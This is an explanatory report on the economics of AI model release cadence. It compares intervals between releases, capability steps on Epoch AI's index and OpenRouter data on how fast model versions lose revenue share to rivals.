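# Why AI developers release large new model generations or frequent small updates

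## What counts as a large or small step, and how often models are released

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, and sell access to them. They release new models often. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.6 in July 2026, with five other releases in between, and then GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Before each release, a developer can wait until it has a large improvement and present it as a *new generation*, usually with a new leading number in the name. Or it can release a smaller improvement sooner as a *point release*, an update within a generation, such as the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5.

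Developers have commercial reasons for both approaches. A large advance attracts attention and investors, while frequent small ones keep customers from switching to rivals but require more testing. The choice also matters to people who work on AI safety, because many of their arguments assume that models' abilities will increase in small steps.

### How developers make a model version

A *model version* is a set of trained weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model behaves, which a developer releases on a given date under a given name. The weights do not change after release, so users get an improvement only when the developer releases another version.

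Work on a version begins with pretraining, in which the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and adjusts its weights until it predicts well what comes next. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport attributes the large improvements in GPT-3 and GPT-4 to this stage, where OpenAI used larger models and more text. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into something people can use. Staff train it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems repeatedly and the training process strengthens whatever led to a correct result. Finally, the developer tests the version for ability and danger, writes up the results, sets a price and reserves the computers that will run it for customers.

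A developer can repeat the later training without repeating the base training, so one base can yield several versions. OpenAI built both o1 and o3 on GPT-4o, according to The Decoder, a technology news site, and gave o3 far more reinforcement learning along with direct access to web and code sources. These were early *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A developer can also sell one release in several forms, as OpenAI did when it shipped GPT-5.2 as Instant, Thinking and Pro (S&P Global, 2026). A new number in the name need not mean a new base. GPT-5 was a family of models plus a router that picks one for each prompt, and the forum post *Notes and updates on GPT-5* argues that it had no brand-new base.

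### Step, interval and rate of progress

A *capability step* is the difference in measured ability between one model and the one before it. Measuring it requires a scale that still works when models outgrow individual tests. The research group Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single number. Epoch AI arbitrarily set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes a human when the model has about a 50% chance of completing it.

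The index has weaknesses. Developers can tune models to well-known benchmarks, a highly specialised model may score low, and old scores change because Epoch AI refits the whole scale as new results come in. Recent scores are also uncertain by about two points either way, so a one-point gap between two models is almost meaningless.

The *release interval* is the time between one developer's successive public releases. It ties the other two quantities together:

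capability step = rate of progress × release interval

Suppose a developer's models improve by 8 points a year and it releases one every six months. Each release is then, on average, 4 points better than the last. If the developer switches to a release every three months and progress continues at the same rate, the average step falls to 2 points. If progress also doubles, to 16 points a year, the average step stays at 4. More frequent releases are therefore smaller on average only if the interval between them shrinks by a larger factor than progress speeds up. Individual steps vary widely around these averages.

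The same research can also produce small or large steps, depending on which models one measures. Suppose a developer finishes a new version every month, each 1 point better than the last. If its staff switch models every two months, they see steps of 2 points, and if the public gets every fourth version, it sees steps of 4. The public model can also differ from the one used inside the company. The Decoder reports that o3 lost some ability when OpenAI adapted it for chat, and that the public o3 did worse than the internal version on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. Outsiders mostly rely on release dates and public test scores, which describe only the public models.

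Step size matters for safety work because what people learn from testing one model may not hold for the next. Developers and outside evaluators test which dangerous tasks a model can do, whether training removed a fault and whether monitors catch misbehaviour. Most of what they find is likely to hold for a successor that is only slightly more able. A larger step makes it more likely that the successor can do something nobody tested for, or that a fix which worked on the weaker model fails. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) uses "generational distance" for the number and scale of the releases that have followed a tested model. In its hand-picked set of 40 studies, the median age of the newest model in each study was 281 days at publication, and 35 of the studies included a model family that already had a public successor. A model can also improve slightly on a general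 index but much more on particular tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 2.4 points higher than GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index, but OpenAI reported gains of 5.8 to 15.1 points on four separate tests. Iacono warns that such company figures mix changes in the model with changes in prompts and tools.

### The release record since 2023

In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models on Tuesday, Meta and Google released Muse Spark 1.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on Wednesday, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that all the companies were speeding up, and partly attributed the cluster of releases to everyone being back from summer holidays, according to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026).

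Observers agree that releases have become more frequent, but published averages for the time between them in 2025 and 2026 range from about 4 days to 73. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), a machine-generated report, uses the loosest rule for what counts as a release and includes 223 from ten developers, 63 of them from OpenAI. Segreto's *The Release Clock* (2026) counts 67 flagship text and reasoning models from seven developers and treats a family launched on one day as a single release. The newspaper Nikkei timed updates of high-performance models at five American and four Chinese companies and found an average interval of 44 days since April 2026, a third of the earlier figure, according to 新浪网's *中美AI模型开发周期缩短至1/3，平均44天* (2026). SwiftAlerts tried to exclude point releases from *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026), but its list includes GPT-5.5.

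| Count | What makes one release | Whose releases | Average interval in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keenable | Any language model on a broad release tracker | Ten developers pooled | 17.4 (2023), 6.6 (2024), 4.3 (2025) |
| Segreto | A flagship model or same-day family | Seven developers pooled | 38 (2023), 29 (2024), 14 (2025), 8 (first half of 2026) |
| Segreto | The same | OpenAI alone | 103 (2024), 52 (2025), 35 (2026) |
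| Segreto | The same | Anthropic alone | 116 (2024), 55 (2025), 29 (2026) |
| 新浪网, relaying Nikkei | An update of a high-performance model | Nine companies, each timed separately | 44 (since April 2026) |
| SwiftAlerts | A major model, with minor updates left out | OpenAI alone; Anthropic alone | 73; 61 (from yearly rates of 5 and 6, mid-2026) |

Most of the spread in these intervals comes from pooling companies together. Eight companies that each release a model every two months will together release about one a week, and the pooled interval keeps falling as new companies join, even if none of them speeds up. Segreto raises this objection to the headline figures in the same piece. The rest of the spread comes from omissions and from different judgements about which releases are major. For OpenAI, leaving out minor updates roughly doubles the interval, from 35 days to 73. Segreto and SwiftAlerts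 both state that Meta had shipped no frontier model since Llama 4 in April 2025, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, with a score within two points of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's best model that spring. Either Segreto and SwiftAlerts missed Muse Spark or they thought it fell short of the frontier.

The figure that travelled furthest also pools developers. On 22 September 2026 a chart spread on X with the claim that a new model had arrived every 73 days in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026. The Chinese outlet behind 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) pointed out that it covered OpenAI and Anthropic together. Release dates reproduce both numbers. In 2023 the two companies launched GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1, and five launches in 365 days make one every 73. For 2026, Epoch AI's dates and press reports together yield six launches by OpenAI and nine by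 Anthropic up to 22 September. Fifteen launches in 265 days make one every 18. (新智元 counted fourteen and got 19.)

Both companies have released major models less often than every 18 days. OpenAI's six launches in 2026 came 46 days apart on average, whereas almost eight months passed between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo in 2023. Anthropic's average gap fell from 126 days in 2023 to 29 in 2026. Each company's gaps shrank four- or fivefold, about as steeply as the chart implies, but from a much higher starting point. Even the 29-day average overstates how often a customer who uses one line of models gets a new one, because Anthropic sells several lines side by side. Its Opus models appeared on 24 November 2025 and then on 5 February, 16 April, 28 May, 24 July and 22 September 2026, an average of 60 days apart.

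Part of this fall can happen only once. Segreto observes that developers used to save everything for a yearly flagship, then learned that they could sell the increments; the next halving would need something new, such as faster training or research that AI systems carry out themselves. There are signs that AI systems are starting to do such research. According to 新智元, Anthropic reported that Claude could independently lead under 1% of its AI research and development work in February 2026 and 26% by August. But release dates don't show the cause, and SwiftAlerts concedes that more funding, better management or simply a decision to ship more often would produce the same pattern.

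Progress sped up over the same years. Epoch AI estimates that the best non-reasoning models improved by 6 index points a year and the best reasoning models, which date from September 2024, by 14. Frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) repeated its analysis with daily values interpolated between releases. The acceleration still appeared on three of four measures. All three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best, so the acceleration may be weaker in other areas.

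The average step at the *frontier*, the highest capability available at a given time, has grown even though new best models now arrive more often. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, a new best non-reasoning model arrived every 80 days on average and improved on the last by 1.3 points on Epoch AI's index. From o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a new best reasoning model arrived every 53 days and improved on the last by 2.2 points. The step grew because the rate of progress more than doubled while the interval fell by only a third. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks, and that the jumps have become "faster but smaller". The jumps are smaller when compared with GPT-4, which Epoch AI credits with a lead of roughly a year, or with the arrival of reasoning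 models, but not when compared with the earlier average.

### Names against measured steps

The step from GPT-4, released in March 2023, to GPT-5, released in August 2025, was large, although many people found GPT-5 a let-down. Epoch AI found that METR's time horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, both in line with the long-term trend. Epoch AI calls its wider comparison naive. It used benchmarks that people cited in each period and that the older model struggled with, because the tests GPT-3 could attempt were too easy for 2025 models. The index shows a similar gain to the time horizon, though. GPT-4 scores 126.2 and GPT-5 scores 150.0, a gain of 23.8 points, which is a 27-fold increase at five points per doubling.

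GPT-5 looked like a small step because OpenAI had released several other models since GPT-4. GPT-4o scored 2.6 points above GPT-4, and o1-preview, o1 and o3 added another 7.0, 6.9 and 4.4. GPT-5 itself added only 2.9, about an eighth of the 23.8-point gain since GPT-4. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), a magazine article, listed these interim models and remarked that OpenAI had apparently thought none of them worthy of the GPT-5 name. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* that earlier releases had already delivered the most impressive gains, and Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* that frequent releases make progress feel slower than it is. If The Decoder is right that o1 and o3 share a base model with GPT-4o, more than 18 of the points came from further training on that base, with no change of generation.

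The size of a step therefore depends on which earlier model the new one is compared with. GPT-5 scores 23.8 points higher than GPT-4, 12.4 higher than GPT-4.5 and 2.9 higher than o3. The comparison with o3 is the useful one for deciding whether old safety tests still apply, because o3 was the closest model to GPT-5 that the public already had. Both comparisons in the table use Epoch AI's scores and leave out the more expensive "Pro" variants.

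| Release | Presented as | Gain on the last model in the same line | Gain on the developer's best earlier public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | New generation | +12.4, on GPT-4.5 | +2.9, on o3 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Point release | −0.4, on GPT-5 | −0.4, on GPT-5 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | Point release | +3.7, on GPT-5.1 | +3.3, on GPT-5 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Point release | +2.2, on GPT-5.4 | +2.2, on GPT-5.4 |
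| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Point release | +5.5, on Opus 4.1 | +3.0, on Sonnet 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Point release | +5.0, on Opus 4.5 | +5.0, on Opus 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | Point release | +1.0, on Opus 4.6 | +1.0, on Opus 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | New generation | +3.9, on Opus 4.8 | −0.9, on Fable 5 |

Version names are a poor guide to the size of a step. Opus 4.5, a point release, improved on Anthropic's best earlier model by as much as GPT-5 improved on OpenAI's, and Opus 4.6 improved by more than either. Some of these differences are within the margin of error, but the gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 is not. The GPT-5 line gained 11 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, in six releases that averaged 1.8 points each, without a change in the leading number. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (Goldman, 2026)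 reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, presented GPT-5.5 as "a new class of intelligence" and admitted at the same briefing that it was probably getting hard to tell one release from another.

A release can make a model more useful in practice without raising its score on an index. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) looks back on a year of daily work with coding agents, which are models that write, run and correct software with little supervision. Willison puts the first turning point in November 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released the GPT-5.1 models. Until then, Willison had to correct Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, so often that it saved little time. With Opus 4.5, the first result was usually right. GPT-5.1 did much the same for OpenAI's agent, Codex, even though the general GPT-5.1 model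 scores no higher than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. Part of the explanation may be that OpenAI also released versions of GPT-5.1 specially for Codex. Another part is that an assistant that errs slightly too often takes more time than it saves, so a small improvement can make it worth using.

Willison's second turning point came in June and July 2026 with Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of the Mythos model that Anthropic had withheld in April. With the right tools, it would keep working until it reached the goal it was given. When Willison asked for help with a display glitch in a web browser, it built its own screenshot mechanism and logging server to find the cause. The third came in September and October, when several models became good at 3D modelling and Opus 5.5, a point release, could judge whether a game was fun. Told to make a strategy game much more enjoyable, it spent twelve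 hours playtesting features and rebalancing the game, and in Willison's view it succeeded. This is one expert user's impression, mostly of programming, and not a measurement. Still, point releases brought about the first turning point and much of the third.

Willison could not decide whether Fable 5.2, from November 2026, was a fourth turning point or another incremental improvement. Globaia charts it at 174 on Epoch AI's index and leaves open whether that month's jump was a one-off. The trend Epoch AI fitted in September predicted about 168, with 174 near the top of its 90% range. But the 168 and the 174 come from different fits of the index, and GPT-4's score changed from 126 in September to 122 on the later chart.

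## How rivals' releases take revenue from an existing model

A developer that holds back a new model to improve it further must go on selling the old one, while its rivals release theirs. The main commercial argument for frequent releases starts from this point:

1. Buyers compare the models on sale and prefer more capable ones, allowing for price.
2. Buyers can switch to another company's model quickly and cheaply.
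3. Rivals often release models that are as good or better.
4. A developer that waits therefore loses revenue, and loses more the longer it waits.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tests this argument most fully, tracking weekly sales of hundreds of model versions. Its results strongly support it for software developers who buy models through an open marketplace, but the evidence is weaker for buyers who find it hard to switch and for some kinds of work.

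### The weekly sales record

The marketplace is OpenRouter, which resells access to models from almost every major developer. Buyers pay the developer's list price plus a small fee, and they can switch models by changing the model name in their program. OpenRouter publishes how many *tokens* each model handles. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write, and developers charge by the token.

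Zhang and colleagues rebuilt OpenRouter's weekly record of token use, mostly from 437 archived copies of its ranking pages. The record covers 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026, when weekly volume grew from 12 billion tokens to 164 trillion. They calculated each version's revenue by multiplying its tokens by its list prices, then divided by the total for all paid versions to get its revenue share. In the median week, the ten largest versions accounted for 88% of revenue.

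The researchers also needed a single scale of capability that covered three years of changing tests. They estimated a single capability level for each version by fitting a statistical model to benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing organisation. The statistical model also estimates the difficulty, noise and sensitivity to capability of each of 40 tests. Versions scored on both older and newer tests link the two sets. GPT-4o as first released in May 2024 scores zero on the resulting scale, and one unit is one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) across the models with a price. The capability of the best available model rose by 1.03 units a year. Scores on this scale correlate at 0.95 with Epoch AI's index, which draws on different benchmarks.

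### How fast a version loses its share

The main result concerns 62 frontier versions, which the paper defines as those in the top tenth for capability at launch. The researchers measured each version's decline from its fourth week because buyers need a few weeks to build a new model into their products. The median version lost half its revenue share within 12 weeks, three quarters within 20 weeks, and about 96% after a year.

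The half-life stays between 10 and 14 weeks under other definitions of the frontier and other rules for including versions. Estimates of the annual fall range from about 91% to 97%. The lowest estimate uses only versions that were still on sale after a year, so it leaves out those that failed sooner.

The paper treats the decline as *obsolescence*, a loss of market value that occurs because better alternatives have appeared. The models don't change, because their weights are fixed, and price changes are too rare to explain the decline. Developers of closed models, which customers can use but not download, change a version's list price in fewer than 5% of months. Most of a version's earnings come early. When Zhang and colleagues divided developers' reported revenue among their versions, the median version's lifetime revenue equaled only five months of sales at its fourth-week rate. Developers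 typically announce a version's retirement 11 months after release, when it has 2.5% of its peak share.

Rivals release models often enough to support the argument that these releases take revenue from an existing model. Researchers picked one leading version from each of four developers and counted the releases by other companies that were better or only slightly worse. Each leading version faced between 48 and 74 of these while it was on sale, more than one every two weeks. Its own developer released between 7 and 19 successors.

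### Who takes the lost share

It is harder to show that rivals' releases cause the decline. Early in 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than 80% of all revenue on OpenRouter. It lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of Anthropic releasing its successor in late February, but rivals also released comparable models in those weeks.

Timing can't separate the two causes in general, either. An existing version's share fell by about 23% on average in the four weeks after a comparable rival release, and by about 21% in the rare four-week periods without one. Versions also didn't lose more when the newcomer was more capable or more popular, although one would expect them to if each release took its own share of customers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overlap between releases, since an eight-week window contains three comparable releases on average and buyers respond to each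 over many weeks.

They therefore looked at which versions gained the share that others lost. As a fixed point of comparison, they used versions at least 26 weeks old whose prices had not changed. They assumed that the appeal of these versions stays constant, so a fall in their combined share must come from better alternatives. They could then attribute each week's shift to the versions that gained from it. The accounts cover the 28 frontier versions still on sale a year after launch.

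| How buyers choose | Share of the loss that went to newer rival versions | Share that went to the developer's own newer versions |
|---|---|---|
| They treat one developer's versions like any other alternatives | 84% (range 63–112%) | 14% (range 10–20%) |
| They swap more readily between versions from one developer | 79% (range 70–86%) | 36% (range 15–62%) |

The figures in a row can add up to more than 100% because the old version can become more appealing in some respects while losing share overall. The ranges in the first row reflect the small number of versions, and those in the second reflect uncertainty about how readily buyers switch between models from the same developer.

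The result also depends on the comparison group. When the minimum age for comparison versions is set between 12 and 45 weeks, rivals account for 76% to 90% of the loss. With a minimum of one year, their share falls to 53%, and almost half of the decline is attributed to the old version's own loss of appeal. The researchers distrust that result because no version was old enough to serve as a comparison in the first year of the data. Ranking each version only against others launched in the same week puts rivals' share at 68%. Rivals are the largest cause in every variant, but their share is less certain than the headline figure of four fifths suggests.

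Revenue that moves to a developer's own successor model stays in the company, unlike revenue lost to a rival. The 96% fall therefore overstates what a developer would save by releasing sooner, because its own new model also makes the old one obsolete.

### What an advantage in capability is worth

To predict how much a developer loses by falling behind, Zhang and colleagues use a logit model, a standard way for economists to describe choices among products. Each buyer picks the version with the highest value to them. That value depends on capability, price, other features such as speed, and a random element that stands for the buyer's particular needs. The model leads to this equation:

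ln(sᵢ / s₀) = θkᵢ − λ ln(pᵢ) + other features

Here sᵢ is a version's share of tokens, kᵢ is its capability and pᵢ is its price. The term s₀ is the share of everything outside the comparison, mainly free versions and models without benchmark scores. The *capability coefficient*, θ, measures how strongly buyers respond to capability, and λ measures how strongly they respond to price.

The estimate of θ is 2.74 per standard deviation of capability, with a standard error of 0.37. One extra standard deviation therefore multiplies a version's share, relative to that outside group, by e^2.74, or about 15. The uncertainty in θ gives a range of about 7 to 32. The estimate comes from comparing versions on sale at the same time, not from an experiment, so it may include the effects of other qualities that tend to accompany capability, such as reliability. Measuring capability with knowledge tests alone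 lowers the estimate to 2.48, and using tests of agents alone lowers it to 2.00.

If prices stay the same, the equation also predicts how fast an unchanged model loses share:

rate of loss = θ × (1 − s) × g

The rate at which a model version loses market share depends on how sensitive buyers are to capability (θ), how much of the market the alternatives hold (1 − s) and how fast those alternatives improve (g). A typical frontier version has a market share (s) of 1.6%, and g is 1.03 a year, which gives a logarithmic rate of loss of 2.78 a year. After a year, the version therefore has e^−2.78, or 6%, of its original share. The accounts of who gained from whom, which use neither θ nor g, gave a rate of 2.56, which would leave 8% after a year.

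A developer's total market share matters more for release decisions than the share of any one version. In early 2026, three developers each held more than 5% of OpenRouter's paid revenue. If those three were equal in size, each would have 27% of the market, and everyone else would have the remaining 19%. A developer of that size that stopped releasing models would lose share at a continuous rate of 2.07 per year, which amounts to 87% of its share in a year.

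The paper also calculates how the share of a developer with 27% of the market changes when its capability moves 0.3 units away from its rivals'. The odds that a given token goes to this developer start at 0.27 to 0.73, or 0.37. A lead of 0.3 units multiplies the odds by e^(2.74 × 0.3), or about 2.3, which raises them to 0.84 and the developer's share to 46%. If it falls 0.3 units behind, the odds drop to 0.16 and its share to 14%. The developer gains 19 percentage points by moving ahead and loses 13 by falling behind, and this difference makes overtaking a rival attractive.

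At 1.03 units a year, 0.3 units of progress takes about three and a half months. If a developer released nothing for that long while all the alternatives kept improving at that rate, its share would roughly halve. After six months, its share would be about 8%. This calculation assumes buyers respond immediately, which they do not.

In this model, cutting prices is a weaker way to keep customers than improving capability. At the main estimate of λ, 0.69, a developer 0.3 units behind would have to cut its price by about 70% to keep its share. This estimate is uncertain because prices rarely change and a more expensive model may have advantages that tests don't measure. Other methods in the paper give values up to about 2, and a price cut of about a third would then be enough. In practice, developers have mostly kept the prices of old versions unchanged. The price of a given level of capability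 fell by about 71% a year on OpenRouter because new models offered more for the money.

### Differences between kinds of work

OpenRouter sorts requests into twelve kinds of use, and models lose share much faster in some than in others. The table shows seven of these uses. The half-life is the time it takes for a frontier version's share of the tokens in that use to halve, and the last column gives the measured rate of decline divided by the rate the formula predicts.

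| Use | Share of classified tokens | Half-life in weeks | Capability coefficient | Measured ÷ predicted decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 9 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Technology | 22% | 14 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Science | 10% | 15 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Role-play | 10% | 29 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Translation | 0.9% | No decline | 1.8 | 0 |
| Trivia | 0.1% | 37 | 0.5 | 1.7 |

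Across all twelve uses, the measured decline averaged 0.96 times the predicted one and ranged from 0.77 to 1.10 times. The formula did about as well on versions released after the period used to estimate the capability coefficients, though the range was wider, from 0.63 to 1.38. It is much less reliable for any single use. Buyers of role-play models appear to care about capability more than buyers in science do, yet they keep their models about twice as long.

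The formula fails most clearly for translation, where it predicts a half-life of about five months but the data show no decline during a version's first year. Zhang and colleagues explain that translation users are still adopting a new version for most of that year, which hides any later fall. Versions more than a year old handle 12% of translation tokens, compared with 0.2% of programming tokens.

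Developers that sell mainly to programmers are therefore under the most pressure to release often. This pressure also looks stronger in OpenRouter's totals than it would in a market with less programming, because programming makes up half of OpenRouter's classified traffic.

### Demand for cheaper models

Most of OpenRouter's traffic goes to models weaker than the best available. *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, a blog post by the investor Tunguz (2026), counts a model as close to the state of the art ("SOTA") if it scored within 10% of the week's best on Artificial Analysis's index. From November 2025 to May 2026, models below that level handled about 84% of the tokens that went to OpenRouter's top named models. In one week of August 2026, six models accounted for 80% of the volume. They averaged 77% of the best score and cost $0.50 per million tokens, compared with $20 for Claude Fable 5.

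This fits the demand equation quite well, even though it looks like evidence that buyers don't care much about capability. If λ is 0.69, a price forty times lower makes up for a capability deficit of about 0.9 units, or about eleven months of progress at the frontier. If buyers are more sensitive to price, the discount makes up for more. A developer can therefore lose customers to a model that is clearly worse than its own, and releasing a cheaper model may do more to keep them than releasing a slightly better one.

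However, a model's share of tokens is a poor measure of its share of revenue. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that models with downloadable weights handled 78% of tokens in late November 2026, up from 31% a year earlier, but closed models still received nearly three quarters of spending. The web-hosting company Vercel runs a similar service, AI Gateway, which passes requests from its customers' applications to models. Downloadable models handled 56% of the gateway's tokens in August 2026 but received only 14% of estimated spending, according to Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026). In June, Anthropic alone received 61% of the gateway's spending while handling 32% of its tokens, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index July 2026* (2026).

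Even companies that pay for expensive models don't immediately move most of their use to the newest one. Tunguz cites figures from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, showing that a month after launch, Fable 5 accounted for 6% of Anthropic's tokens and 11% of its revenue from these companies. Tunguz expects each new top model to win less business than the last, because cheaper ones are now good enough for most work. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this, as their capability coefficient fell from 3.19 before May 2025 to 2.56 afterwards. The uncertainty in the two estimates is larger than the gap between them, so the fall may not be real.

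### When share falls but revenue holds

The 96% fall is in share of a growing market. Total paid revenue on OpenRouter rose about twelvefold over the first year of a typical frontier version. The median version still on sale at the end of that year had lost 91% of its share but earned only 8% less in dollars than in its fourth week. When Zhang and colleagues ranked frontier versions only against others launched the same week, the fall in dollars was 39%.

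OpenRouter has grown faster than the large developers' total revenue, so these figures probably understate the fall in revenue for the market as a whole. With OpenAI's and Anthropic's growth as the benchmark, the same version's revenue would fall by 67% to 78%. Either way, part of what a developer loses by waiting in a growing market is new business that goes to others, and its current income can hold up for a while.

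That protection lasts only while spending keeps growing. OpenRouter reports that paid spending rose 8.4-fold between early January and late November 2026, but that weekly spending has not kept pace with token growth since early October. On AI Gateway, spending rose by 37% in July 2026 alone, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). If spending levels off, a loss of share will cause a roughly proportional loss of revenue.

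A developer's revenue also lasts longer than that of any of its versions. In the OpenRouter data, when a release put a developer further ahead, the developer's extra revenue showed no measurable decline over the following year, although the estimate is very uncertain. Anthropic had the largest revenue in 106 of 116 weeks, while revenue from its individual versions rose and fell. It released 8 of the 30 frontier versions in that period, and the median one came a week after a rival's. This is consistent with frequent releases protecting revenue, but it does not show how much Anthropic would have lost by releasing less often, since no leading developer in the data did so.

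### Switching costs and "model fatigue"

OpenRouter's customers are probably the easiest in the market to lose. Zhang and colleagues describe them as the buyers most sensitive to price and capability, and many choose the service because it lets them switch. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts, which switch more slowly because they have to check a new model against their own systems. The data also exclude developers' own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, where the developer usually changes the default model itself, so an old version can lose its users quickly without the company losing any customers.

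Even on OpenRouter, buyers take time to switch models. When the models on offer change, buyers make about 12% of the remaining adjustment each week, so half of the full adjustment takes about five and a half weeks. A short delay therefore reduces a developer's share less than the earlier example implies. If the developer with a 27% share fell 0.3 units behind and caught up four weeks later, its share would fall to about 21%, not 14%. Buyers with a lot of traffic can recover the cost of testing and integrating a new model within weeks, but small buyers may never recover it.

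Vercel's customers also change models quickly. In *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, Cawley (2026) reported in November that models have a half-life of six weeks in the company's data and that most traffic runs on models less than two months old. OpenRouter's 12-week half-life covers only frontier versions and their share of revenue, so it need not match Vercel's. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* (2026) covers seven months in which more than 200,000 teams used AI Gateway. High-volume workloads there used over 30 different models on average, so heavy users are also well placed to switch.

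Fast adoption does not always mean that a rival has lost revenue. Claude Fable 5 reached 22% of the request volume of Claude Opus 4.8 within four days of its release, but both models belong to Anthropic. Vercel's *Jev is the fastest-adopted model in AI Gateway history* reports that Jev, from TypeSafe AI, reached more than twice the share of teams on its first day that any other recent launch did. Jev cannot write text. It returns decisions with confidence scores (Constantin, 2026, *TypeSafe Jev*), so its fast adoption is little evidence about demand for small improvements in general models.

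Some teams also keep older models for a long time. In mid-November 2026, Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* (2026) showed 10.2% of teams using Claude Haiku 4.5, slightly more than were using the much newer and more capable Opus 5.5. Many teams use several models at once, so they can add a new one without dropping an old one.

Buyers have begun to complain about the work of comparing new models. According to IT之家, Zhen Lu, the head of the start-up Runpod, told CNBC during the cluster of releases in early September 2026 that "model fatigue" had become a real problem. Company heads and IT managers were spending a lot of time comparing prices and abilities. Suresh Vasudevan, who runs Clockwork Systems, said a firm like his might want to evaluate ten models for a task but test only five, because each test uses costly computing power.

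Switching can take a lot of work, even between versions of the same model line. In *I Ship Slower Than the Models Change* (Bartak, 2026), a software maker describes a quarter in which decisions about models came less than three weeks apart. Responding to a government ban on one model took a day of work, while a voluntary move to a new version took a month. This is one small firm's experience, but it shows why a buyer might ignore an update that offers only a modest gain.

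Fatigue from testing new models can help a developer that waits, because its customers will stay with the model they have once they stop testing others. Fatigue also makes a small release less valuable, because fewer buyers will try it.

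## When a larger step to overtake a rival pays

If buyers ignore small updates, a developer may benefit from saving its improvements for a model that clearly beats what its rivals sell. Suppose a rival's best model scores two points higher than the developer's on a capability index. The developer can *match* the rival by releasing a model two points better than its last, or it can keep working until it has gained four points and pass the rival in one step, which economists call *leapfrogging*. A developer that already leads may aim for *deterrence* by building a lead so large that rivals stop trying to catch up.

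Overtaking a rival takes longer than matching it, and the developer loses customers in the meantime. Whether the larger step pays depends on how many customers a lead attracts and how long the lead lasts.

### Why a lead can attract so many customers

Zhang and colleagues estimated a demand equation from OpenRouter's sales. In this equation, a developer's market share follows an S-shaped curve as its models improve relative to its rivals'. The table extends the earlier example of a developer that has 27% of the market when its models are as capable as its rivals'. One unit of capability is roughly a year of progress at the frontier.

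| Capability relative to rivals, in units | Market share | Gain from the last 0.3 units, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 6.7% | |
| −0.3 | 14.0% | 7.3 |
| 0 | 27.0% | 13.0 |
| +0.3 | 45.7% | 18.7 |
| +0.6 | 65.7% | 20.0 |
| +0.9 | 81.3% | 15.6 |

The slope of this curve is θs(1 − s), where s is the developer's share and θ is the capability coefficient. A small improvement wins over buyers who were nearly undecided, and under this equation such buyers are most numerous when the developer has half the market. Each improvement of the same size therefore brings in more customers than the one before until the developer's share reaches 50%, and fewer after that. If the profit margin stays constant, profit follows the same curve.

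A developer with 27% of the market would therefore gain from an equal chance of ending up 0.3 units ahead or 0.3 units behind, because its average share would be 30%. Falling behind also lets a developer save money, because improving gains it little when its share is small. When Zhang and colleagues simulated developers that adjust their investment continuously, they found no stable outcome in which all the developers stayed level. A developer 0.3 units behind invested almost nothing, while one 0.3 units ahead invested enough to keep up with the frontier.

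The S-shape is an assumption, however. The sales data determine how steep the curve is, but in every logit model the curve is steepest at a share of 50%. Nobody has checked whether real developers' sales follow the same curve when they take a large lead.

The curve also gives a rule for when to release. Let Δ be the improvement a developer has ready but has not released, g the yearly growth of Δ, G(Δ) the extra yearly profit from releasing it, F the release cost and r the interest rate. If rivals stand still, the best time to release comes when

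gG′(Δ) / r = G(Δ) − rF

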